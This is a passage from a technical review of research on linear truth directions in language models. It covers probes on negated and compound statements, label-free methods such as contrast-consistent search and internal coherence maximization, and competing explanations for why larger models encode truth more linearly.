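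The choice of layer also helped the probes. For each model, Bao and colleagues picked the layer with the highest ratio of variance between classes to variance within them. When P dominates, plain and negated statements cancel in this ratio, so the method tends to select layers where G is strong and a probe is most likely to work on negated statements. In Llama 2 7B, most topics had no clear peak at any layer, so its result of zero may partly reflect a poorly chosen layer. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, while Poulis and colleagues' probe at layer 8 of the same model was reversed, which shows how much the choice of layer can matter.

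Bao and colleagues conclude that capable models don't need TTPD, because the affirmative direction moves closer to the general one as capability increases. In the two-direction model, this means that P shrinks relative to G. The counts are consistent with that. Their other evidence is that, in Llama 3.1 8B, TTPD behaved much like a mass-mean probe when judging yes/no answers about a passage. This is weak evidence because they trained the mass-mean probe on both affirmative and negated statements, so it should point roughly along G whether or not P is small.

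Llama 2 70B goes against the trend, since the mass-mean probe trained on cities did much worse on negated cities at 70B than at 13B. Both models belong to the same generation, so comparing them is a better test of size than comparing models across generations. Bao and colleagues did not include Llama 2 70B, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

City statements seem to be a special case in this model. Marks and Tegmark report that mass-mean probes trained on cities and negated cities also did poorly at 70B when averaged over all test sets, while those trained on the two number datasets did well. They have no explanation for this. The fall in accuracy shows that size alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it concerns only one topic, one type of probe and one choice of layer per model, which isn't enough to conclude that larger models handle negation worse.

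Bürger and colleagues' results can't settle the question because the models they tested are close in size and come from three different training recipes. They found the same two-dimensional structure in the chat version of Llama 2 13B, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, and both versions of Llama 3 8B. G alone separated true from false less well in Gemma 7B than in the other models, and using P too would have raised accuracy there considerably. They list larger models as a question for future work.

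The smallest model measured directly, Qwen2.5 1.5B, shows a near-total reversal, which fits a trend with size, but the model comes from yet another family. The length of P relative to G would be more informative than any of these scores because it shows how close a model is to the tipping point. Researchers could calculate this ratio at every layer from data they already have. Comparing its lowest value across model sizes within one family would remove most of the problems with layer choice.

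### "And" and "or"

Compound statements, such as "It is the case both that Oxford is in England and that Lima is in Chile", test whether a truth direction still works on more complicated grammar. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data improved the separation of true and false compounds, although the compounds contain no "not". Then adding compound statements improved it only slightly, so most of the usable signal lies along G.

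However, compound statements seem to share a weak truth direction of their own. After the researchers removed G and P, probes trained on plain and negated statements failed on compound statements, but adding "and" statements to the training data restored transfer to both "and" and "or" statements.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bao and colleagues' probes beat chance on compound statements with "and" and with "or" for every topic. They did worse on "or" than on "and" for animals, chemical elements and translations, possibly because "or" is harder for the model to interpret.

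These scores are less impressive than they look, because a probe could do well by judging only the last claim. In the "and" datasets, each claim is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the compounds are true. The last claim is true in all of the true compounds and false in about 59% of the false ones, so judging it alone would give about 79% accuracy. In most of the "or" datasets, every true compound has one right and one wrong ending in random order, and every false one has two wrong endings, so the same shortcut would give 75%.

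TTPD averaged 75.1% across both kinds. Since researchers read the activation at the full stop, right after the last claim, this shortcut is plausible. To rule it out, they would need to score the probes separately on compounds where the last claim and the whole statement differ in truth value.

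## Finding truth without labels in models of different sizes

A supervised probe learns from statements labeled true or false. Label-free methods rely on structure, such as the fact that a statement and its opposite can't both be true. These methods should work better in larger models if truth is more prominent in their activations. On clean datasets, label-free methods do about as well as supervised probes. But when the data contain another prominent feature, such as someone's opinion, they often find that feature instead, even in models with 70 billion parameters.

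### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known of these methods, contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS takes questions with two possible answers and appends each answer in turn, producing pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One member of each pair is true, but the data has no labels showing which.

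The two activations in a pair differ in their last word as well as in truth. To remove the effect of the last word, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. They then train a linear probe on the results. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the "Yes" and "No" versions, the loss for the pair is the sum of two terms:

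consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the confidence loss penalises pairs in which neither output is close to 0. After training, the probability that the answer is yes is the average of the two estimates, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)].

Suppose activations had two entries, the first for truth and the second for the last word. The "Yes" version of the cat question is at (1, 3) and the "No" version is at (−1, −3). If yes is the right answer to half the questions, the "Yes" versions average (0, 3) and the "No" versions average (0, −3), so normalising moves the pair to (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A probe with weights (2, 0) gives p⁺ = σ(2) = 0.88 and p⁻ = σ(−2) = 0.12. The consistency loss is 0, the confidence loss is about 0.014, and the probability of yes is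 0.88.

A probe that reads only the last word, with weights (0, 2), outputs 0.5 for both versions and has a loss of 0.25. Without normalisation, it would output 0.998 and 0.002, and its loss would be almost zero even though it would answer yes to every question.

The loss doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups is the true one, because a probe with weights (−2, 0) has the same loss as the one with weights (2, 0) but gives the opposite answers. Burns and colleagues tried both signs and kept the one with the higher accuracy on the test set, which uses a small amount of label information. They also describe a way to choose the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group where the probe puts the joined statement is therefore the false one.

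CCS doesn't judge statements one at a time. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) point out that the final probability exceeds 0.5 exactly when p⁺ is larger than p⁻. This happens when

θ · (h⁺ − h⁻) > 0

where θ is the probe's direction and h⁺ and h⁻ are the normalised activations. The method therefore needs only the difference between two answers, which is an easier task than separating all true statements from all false ones with a single threshold. Its outputs are also poor measures of confidence. On one set of yes-or-no questions, probes on one part of a model called UnifiedQA gave more extreme outputs and were 52% accurate. Probes on another part had outputs close to 0.5 and were 98% accurate.

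### Early models and Llama 2

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering review sentiment, news topics, common sense and reading comprehension. The table compares the average accuracy of CCS (middle column) with that of asking the model directly and that of logistic regression with labels.

| Model | Direct answer | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
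| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| T0 | 90.5% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy when T0, which had trained on nine of the ten datasets, was left out, compared with 67.2% for direct answers and 83.7% for supervised probes. Starting the prompt with absurd questions and answers cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS rose slightly to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues hoped to show that CCS works even when a model imitates false text, but a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so direct answers may have become less accurate because the prompt was unfamiliar.

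These results are weak evidence about the effect of size. T5, with 11 billion parameters, did worse than the much smaller DeBERTa, but the models also have three different architectures. The clearest comparison is between T5 and UnifiedQA, which is T5 with further training on answering questions. This training raised the accuracy of CCS by more than 10 points, and CCS then trailed a supervised probe by 8 points instead of 13.

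The three sizes of Llama 2 provide a better test. Marks and Tegmark trained CCS on city statements paired with their negations, and on "larger than" statements paired with "smaller than" ones. At 7B, mass-mean probes transferred worse than both CCS and logistic regression. At 13B and 70B, all three were comparable. CCS therefore improved with size along with the supervised probes, and training without labels did not obviously hurt it, even in the smallest model.

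Adding a CCS direction to the activations of false Spanish statements also had a larger effect in the 70B model. In the table, a value of 1 again means the full effect.

| Training statements | Probe | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | CCS | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.81 |
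| Larger than and smaller than | CCS | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Larger than and smaller than | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.66 |

The CCS scores are close to the logistic regression scores in every case. Whatever made logistic regression directions more effective at 70B, including how the experiment scales them, probably did the same for CCS directions.

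Marks and Tegmark designed these datasets to vary in little except truth, so there were few other features for an unsupervised method to find instead. Levinstein and Herrmann got poor results with CCS on less controlled statements, using a 33-billion-parameter model, so whether the method works at all may depend more on the quality of the data than on the size of the model.

### Why prominence matters

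Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features more prominently, where a prominent feature is one along which the activations vary a lot. This would help CCS in particular, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) show in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two members along some direction. Normalising gives both an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is

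Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when both members of a pair are far from zero, which makes the probe's outputs confident. The last term adds to the variance when the members are on opposite sides of zero, which makes the outputs consistent. Pair differences therefore tend to vary a lot along a direction with a low CCS loss.

If this is right, taking the direction of greatest variance should work about as well as CCS. Burns and colleagues tested this by applying principal component analysis (PCA) to the pair differences. It averaged 70.1%, only 1.1 points less than CCS. Fry and colleagues, with a slightly different set of models and data, got 73% for PCA and 71% for CCS. Random directions averaged 64%. Keeping the better of two signs would raise guessing to only about 52% on 400 questions, so much of the accuracy comes from using pairs. Subtracting one member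 of a pair from the other removes most of what they share, and truth is often a large part of what remains.

As with transfer between topics, a larger model helps only if truth becomes more prominent relative to other features. Suppose truth shifts the pair differences by 2 in either direction, while an unrelated feature shifts them by 3. PCA picks out the unrelated feature and is right about half the time. If the shifts in a larger model are 5 for truth and 4 for the unrelated feature, PCA picks out truth and accuracy jumps. If they are 5 and 7, PCA is still right only about half the time, although a supervised probe would benefit from the stronger truth signal. Label-free accuracy could therefore change abruptly with size even if the representation of truth improves gradually.

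### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions does. Let h(q) be 1 for the questions that have some property and 0 for the rest. The property could be whether the question mentions an animal. Now define a probe by

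p⁺ = h(q), p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is min(h, 1 − h)², which is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to each question is h(q).

A second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Replacing each output p with 1 − p on any set of questions reverses a probe's answers to them but leaves p⁺ and p⁻ exactly as consistent as before. The original confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Once Farquhar and colleagues correct this flaw, the replacement doesn't change the confidence loss either. So any set of answers can achieve the same loss as any given probe.

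The theorems allow probes of any form. A linear probe can't express every property, but it can fit almost any labelling of a few hundred examples, especially in a larger model, so the loss rules out very few properties in practice. The method works only if training happens to select truth over the other properties, and the variance argument suggests that training selects whichever property is most prominent.

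Farquhar and colleagues tested label-free methods on film reviews. They added "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, the methods' accuracy at identifying whether a review was positive fell to about 50%. PCA distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Supervised probes still worked, so the model still encoded whether the reviews were positive.

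They then replaced the random words with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The methods accurately predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

This works because the final answer matches Alice's opinion in only one member of each pair. The opinion itself appears in both and should cancel, but the match does not. If Alice thinks the review is positive, for example, only the version ending in "positive" matches. Which version matches depends on her opinion, so the sign of the difference varies from question to question, as it does for truth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect this match between words rather than anything like a representation of Alice's beliefs.

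In a subtler test, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, but did not give her opinion on the question being asked. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics. PCA was mostly unaffected. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on this dataset in three other models, so it is weaker evidence than the first two experiments.

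### Whether size helps truth or its competitors

Farquhar and colleagues also tested two smaller models, the 11-billion-parameter T5 and an instruction-tuned version of it. A single mention of Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the methods in both T5 and Chinchilla, which is about six times as large. In the instruction-tuned T5, Alice had to repeat the opinion several times to mislead them. Instruction tuning made the model more resistant in these tests, but size had no obvious effect.

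Label-free methods did better on the larger model, Chinchilla, than on T5 when the questions were about the topic of a text. On T5, they were near chance even without a distraction, although a supervised probe could solve the task. In Chinchilla, the right answer was the most prominent difference, and PCA did well even after the researchers added random words. But the instruction-tuned T5 also did well on topics, and Chinchilla differs from T5 in architecture and training as well as size.

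Features that compete with truth may also become more prominent in larger models. Predicting text often requires a model to track what a speaker believes, and Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups. A character's beliefs can be as logically consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency conditions may not exclude them. If larger models represent both truth and other people's beliefs more prominently, size alone won't determine which of the two a label-free method finds.

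Measuring this directly would be fairly easy. Researchers could add the same opinion to the same questions, run them through each size of one model family, and compare how much the pair differences vary along the truth and opinion directions. The accuracy of random directions could serve as a cruder measure. In Fry and colleagues' results, that accuracy ranged from 56% in GPT-Neo to 73% in DeBERTa, and CCS also did worst in GPT-Neo.

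### A direction from pairs alone

Vicidomini's single axis gives results without labels in models of several sizes. It is the direction along which the two statements in a pair differ most, as with "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

The axis doesn't depend on which statement in each pair is true. If d is the difference between the two activations in a pair, the calculation uses only the sum of ddᵀ over all pairs, where ddᵀ is a table of the products of d's entries. Swapping the two statements changes d to −d, but the minus signs cancel in each product, so ddᵀ stays the same. Labels are needed only to decide which end of the axis means true.

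This still depends more on human knowledge than CCS does. Someone who writes a pair about the Sun has to know that one statement is true and the other false, but anyone can add "Yes" and "No" to a yes-or-no question without knowing the answer.

In the scores reported earlier for Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Granite, this axis and a supervised probe both improved with model size, while the gap between them changed little. So in these small models, size improved the label-free axis mainly by strengthening the truth signal that both methods use.

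When the data contain both plain and negated statements, the method can return Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction P instead of the general truth direction G. With equal numbers of each kind of statement, the sum of ddᵀ is proportional to

(G + P)(G + P)ᵀ + (G − P)(G − P)ᵀ = 2GGᵀ + 2PPᵀ

The mixed terms cancel, so if G and P are perpendicular, the longer one comes out first. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, P was longer. A probe along P would be right about plain statements and wrong about negated ones.

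How the researcher forms the pairs matters here. Vicidomini's pairs change the fact and keep the polarity, while Marks and Tegmark's CCS pairs for cities keep the fact and change the polarity, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". In Bürger and colleagues' model, the activations for these two statements are μ + G + P and μ − G + P, so P cancels and the difference is 2G. For a false statement and its negation, the difference is −2G. These pairs should therefore isolate the general direction even in a model where P is longer. This could be one reason CCS did well on the 7B Llama 2, where Bao and colleagues' probes for plain statements failed on negation for every topic.

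If P becomes shorter relative to G in more capable models, as Bao and colleagues argue, Vicidomini's method should eventually start to return G first. The published result covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

### Removing competing features

Laurito and colleagues try to remove competing features before training the probe. They average the two activations in each pair, group similar averages into clusters, and normalise the "Yes" and "No" versions separately within each cluster. Since each pair contains one true and one false version, truth largely cancels in the average and shouldn't affect the clusters. A feature that both versions share, such as Alice's opinion, remains in the average.

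This handles the matching problem. In a cluster where Alice always thinks the review is positive, every version ending in "positive" matches her opinion, so subtracting the cluster's average removes the match.

When each prompt to Mistral 7B ended with a random word, cluster normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and that of PCA from 51% to 81%. A supervised probe reached 94%. Cluster normalisation also helped on average across six models, but most have about 7 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the benefit changes with size. The method depends on the competing feature being prominent enough to form clusters, and Laurito and colleagues say it doesn't solve the problem of separating a model's own knowledge from knowledge it simulates.

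### Labels that predict one another

A newer method uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) look for a set of true/false labels that makes sense to the model as a whole. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures how well the labels predict one another. For each example, the researchers show the model all the other labelled examples and take the log-probability it gives to the remaining label. P(D) is the sum of these log-probabilities. I(D) counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between P(D) and I(D).

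Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight randomly labeled examples and then considers one example at a time. The model assigns each example the most probable label given the other labels, and the algorithm fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the changes if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep them, with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then use the labels to fine-tune or prompt the model.

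| Task | CCS | ICM | Human-provided labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

ICM used Llama 3.1 8B for the maths task and the 70B version for the other two tasks. It nearly matched correct labels on the first two tasks and beat individual human annotators' labels on the third. CCS did far worse, even though Wen and colleagues chose its best layer and sign for each task. However, ICM can also fine-tune the whole model, whereas CCS trains only a linear probe, so the comparison doesn't isolate how each method finds labels.

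On TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues found that ICM did moderately worse than training on correct labels with the 8B model, but about equally well with the 70B model. This is some of the best evidence that size reduces the need for labels, because both models belong to the same generation and the comparison directly measures the gap between ICM and training on correct labels. But the gap at 8B depends on the task, since ICM came within about a point of correct labels on the maths with a model of that size. TruthfulQA is also a public benchmark from 2021, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training data included it. If it did, the larger model might remember more of it.

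*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of ICM and related methods. It treats the pretrained model as a source of prior expectations, so the most coherent set of labels is the one that has the shortest description under the model. On this view, a better pretrained model should produce better labels. But the most coherent labels need not be the true ones. Wen and colleagues show this with a task in which a poem counts as the better of two if it mentions the sun. ICM did no better than guessing with the 70B model, because nothing the model learned about good poems favors that rule.

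### Tests with realistic distractions

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods under less favourable conditions, including CCS, PCA and a method related to ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly relabels its own examples.

The first tests used Llama 3.1 8B. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The size of the drop probably reflects how prominent each feature is in the model.

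They also used political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers followed the political leaning labels. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, the answers of almost every method agreed more with the political leaning labels than with the accuracy labels. The exceptions were ensembles that combine many principal components.

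Canavan and colleagues used the 70B version to test methods on questions without a factual answer. They mixed maths solutions with political opinions and measured how much each contributed to the variation in a method's scores. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the opinions. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but the maths always accounted for less than 60% of the variation. A share of 50% would mean equal confidence in both. Canavan and colleagues note that the mixture is artificial, but the result shows that these methods can give confident scores to opinions even with a 70B model.

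Their one direct comparison of sizes involved detecting malicious computer commands after training on data that were almost all safe. No label-free method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 with either the 8B or the 70B model. A supervised probe trained only on "larger than" statements scored 0.67 with the 8B model and 0.87 with the 70B one. On this task, a few easy labels were much more useful with the larger model, but the label-free methods remained weak.

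## Why larger models might encode truth more linearly

Training must create the truth direction, since Bao and colleagues found almost no trace of one in a model with random weights. It is less clear why training would create a more prominent or more general direction in a larger model. Larger models store more facts, but that alone doesn't make one direction separate true from false statements on several topics.

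There are four main candidate explanations: larger models form more general concepts, models learn to track how reliable a text is, models infer what kind of author wrote it, or wider models have more room for separate features. Some of these attribute the effect mainly to the model and others mainly to its training text, so they predict different results when only the model or only the training text grows.

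### From surface features to general concepts

Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more general concepts. Small models mostly represent surface features, such as whether a statement contains a particular word. Medium-sized models may represent narrower concepts than truth, such as close association or accurate recall of a fact. Large models can represent truth itself, which true statements on very different topics share.

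They add, more tentatively, that activations may go through a similar progression from layer to layer. In the 13B Llama 2, true and false statements start to separate in the early-middle layers, and statements joined by "and" separate later than simple ones. The reversal between plain and negated city statements also disappears only in later layers. A larger model might then represent truth more generally because it has more layers in which to complete this progression.

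If so, depth should matter more than width, which is the length of the activations. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, provide data for checking this. They trained probes on short true and false statements from Wikidata, using 20 base models from five families and up to a million labels per model. Their main probe reads every layer and every token. For the seven sizes of Qwen2.5, its error (1 − AUROC) closely follows

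error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of size cuts the error by about 14%. The 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, but the formula gives errors of about 0.14 and 0.10, and no model is more than 0.012 away from it. So the error can fall without any increase in depth.

Wu and Wei also tried a simpler probe on one layer at a time. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the model, from layer 16 of 24 in the smallest to layer 64 of 80 in the largest. Larger models therefore seem to spread the computation of truth over more layers rather than finish it in a fixed number. The statements tested were all simple facts, though, so extra layers could still help with negated or compound statements.

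The hierarchy hypothesis describes a pattern but doesn't explain why a larger model trained on the same text would represent truth more prominently. An explanation has to start with why a model that only predicts text would benefit from representing truth at all.

### Tracking whether a text is reliable

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true ones, and false statements near other false ones. A model that detects an error early in a text can then predict the rest of it better.

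They tested this idea on artificial data. Each example has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute (for example, "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British"). With probability ρ, both attributes are right; otherwise, both are random. Correct and random examples don't differ in style, so the model can judge an example's reliability only by comparing the first attribute with the one it has learned for that subject.

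Suppose there are A possible attributes, where A is large. The average cost of predicting the second attribute, in bits, is

- without tracking reliability: H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ A
- with tracking: (1 − ρ) log₂ A

where H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). The model therefore saves H(ρ) bits by tracking reliability. This is 1 bit if half the examples are true, 0.72 if 80% are, and 0.08 if 99% are.

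The simplest model they studied has one attention layer followed by normalisation, which divides each activation by its length. It comes to encode truth as follows:

1. It memorises the usual attribute of each subject.
2. It learns to add the memorised attribute to the activation and subtract the one in the text. If they match, they cancel, which leaves a shorter vector.
3. Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction.
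4. Normalisation also scales up the shorter vectors more, so the model becomes more confident in its memorised answer for the second subject when the first statement was true.

A small example shows why the third step, normalisation, matters. Suppose an activation has a constant first entry, a second entry for "Paris" and a third for "Rome". "France's capital, Paris" and "Italy's capital, Rome" both give (1, 0, 0), because the memorised and observed attributes cancel. "France's capital, Rome" gives (1, 1, −1), and "Italy's capital, Paris" gives (1, −1, 1). The true statements lie halfway between the two false ones, so no linear probe can separate them. After normalisation, the first entry is still 1 for true statements but 0.58 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.8 on that entry separates them.

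Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of a one-layer model, with 99% of the examples true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but true and false examples became linearly separable only after about 7,500. Around the same time, the model learned to be less confident in its memorised answer after a false statement. Small transformers trained on sentences from CounterFact went through the same two phases. But each of these transformers learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction would transfer between topics.

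The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so the resignation in "The minister did not resign" would be labelled certainly false even if the sentence is true. The result may therefore show only that negations cluster.

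Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether a real model develops in the same way, using copies of Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in training. They placed either true or false statements before a factual prompt and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases.

| Training text so far | Right completions | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion tokens | under 1% | 0.47 |
| 6 billion tokens | 24% | 0.59 |
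| 42 billion tokens | 66% | 0.75 |
| 126 billion tokens | 77% | 0.80 |
| 300 billion tokens | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, recall and the truth signal rose together, with no sharp second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because training keeps exposing a real model to new facts. They also found no evidence that normalisation produced the signal, which built up gradually over many layers. These results are therefore compatible with the proposed incentive, but not with the normalisation mechanism.

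The incentive to encode truth comes from the text, so it is the same for models of every size. Size should matter mainly because a model has to store facts before it can check statements against them. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the width of their one-layer model and the number of facts, true and false examples became separable at every width except the smallest, 32. This suggests that separation requires a minimum width rather than improving steadily as width increases. Facts in real text range from common to rare, so each larger model might pass the minimum for more of them, producing a smooth trend. That trend would come from larger models knowing more facts rather than representing truth better.

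### Inferring a truthful author

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) offer a related explanation that gives more weight to who wrote the text. Truthful sources, such as public health agencies and reputable newspapers, may share a formal style and agree on many facts. A model that groups these sources into a "truthful persona" can predict that a member of the group will also be right about a new topic.

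In a test on Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Llama, a linear probe could predict from the question alone, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be truthful. Since the answer didn't exist yet, the probe probably detected the question's style or a false assumption in it.

Fine-tuning Alpaca on truthful answers from TruthfulQA raised its share of truthful answers to unrelated TruthfulQA questions from 39% to 74%. On a separate set of misconceptions, the share rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Some of the larger gain may therefore come from patterns specific to TruthfulQA, where "no" is often the right answer.

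In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested the role of training text more directly. They created arithmetic symbols with two meanings each and designated one meaning as true. For example, a symbol's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. In one corpus, two authors mostly used the true meanings of all the symbols and two others mostly used the false ones. In another, each author was truthful about a different set of symbols.

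Probes trained on half of the symbols to predict whether the model would answer truthfully did better on the other half when the corpus contained consistently truthful authors. All the models had four layers and a width of 128, so the difference came from the training text. If the same holds for large language models, extra parameters won't produce a general truth direction unless the training text contains sources that are reliable across topics.

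However, style can't explain everything. Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements use identical templates, so a model needs factual information to tell them apart. The persona hypothesis better explains why a model would group different kinds of truth together than how it identifies a particular statement as true.

Both explanations depend on regularities in text, so they suggest that a model of any size could treat a sufficiently consistent falsehood as true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested a behavioural version of this prediction. The training data contained each of 5,000 maths problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. Krestnikov added up the probabilities the model assigned to the correct solution and to every error the data generator could produce, then measured the correct solution's share of that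 total. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

With random errors, only the largest model preferred correct solutions. The smaller models scored low partly because they spread probability over errors that never appeared in the data. With a consistent false rule, no model preferred the truth, and scores were slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter. Models did prefer the truth over one other false rule, which corrupted only the first step of a solution, so consistency isn't the only factor. These results concern outputs, so they don't rule out a truth signal in the activations. But they provide no evidence that size alone leads a model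 to favour truth over an equally common and equally regular falsehood.

### Room for more features

Under the capacity explanation, models represent many more features than their activations have entries, so the directions for different features have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. If the features far outnumber the *m* entries, at least one pair of unit-length directions must have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/√m or more. This minimum is 0.016 for the smallest Llama 3 model, with 4,096 entries, and 0.008 for the largest, with 16,384.

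Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that this interference can explain why wider models predict text better. In their toy model, error falls in inverse proportion to the model's width across a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open models follow a similar pattern, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 compared with the predicted 1. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these measurements concern the final part of the model, which turns activations into words. They don't show that interference limits the representation of truth in earlier layers.

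We can still estimate how interference would affect a truth probe. Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1, and each of *k* other active features randomly adds or subtracts 1/√m, where *m* is the model's width. The noise in the scores then has a standard deviation of √(k/m). With 1,024 such features and a width of 1,024, the standard deviation is 1 and the probe's AUROC is about 0.92. At a width of 4,096, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the AUROC rises to about 0.998.

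Real probes improve much more slowly than in the example, where quadrupling the width cuts the error by a factor of more than 30. At a fixed depth, quadrupling the width gives a model about 16 times as many parameters, and Wu and Wei's formula for Qwen2.5 implies that this would cut the error by a little under half. This difference suggests that most of the remaining errors have another cause, such as facts the model hasn't learned. A wider model may also have more features active at once, which would cancel some of the benefit.

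Interference could still affect which probes work. With enough labels, logistic regression can tilt its direction away from overlapping features, but a mass-mean probe can't. Extra width should therefore help mass-mean probes most. This fits the Llama 2 results, where mass-mean probes caught up with the other probes between the 7B and 13B models.

Wu and Wei's results on labels also fit the capacity hypothesis. A probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance, while a probe on the largest needed 240. But we would expect the same if truth became more prominent, so these results don't favour the capacity hypothesis over the hierarchy hypothesis.

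The improvement from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B is the strongest evidence against the idea that smaller models lack the room to encode truth linearly, because the two models have the same width and number of layers.

### What happens when only size or only data grows

The four explanations don't all make exact predictions, but they lead us to expect different patterns.

| Explanation | Larger model, same text | More text, same size |
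|---|---|---|
| General concepts | Truth overtakes narrower features, so probes transfer better | Unclear, though the same progression is possible |
| Reliable texts | Little change once the model can store the facts | The model learns facts first and a truth direction later |
| Truthful authors | Little change, unless larger models notice subtler cues | Improvement if the text has sources that are reliable across topics |
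| Capacity | All features interfere less as width grows | Little change, or more interference as the model learns more features |

Llama 2 provides the main test of transfer across model sizes trained on the same amount of text. From the 13B model to the 70B model, the reversal on number comparisons disappeared, as the hierarchy hypothesis predicts, but transfer from plain to negated city statements got worse.

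Pythia would provide a cleaner test, but the closest experiment on it, in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026), concerns memory for the prompt, not truth. Each prompt assigned tasks to several names and then asked for one name's task. The experiment used a linear probe on a middle layer to identify the right task. By the end of training, the probe's accuracy was still close to chance in the 160M and 410M models, but between 0.65 and 0.71 in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models.

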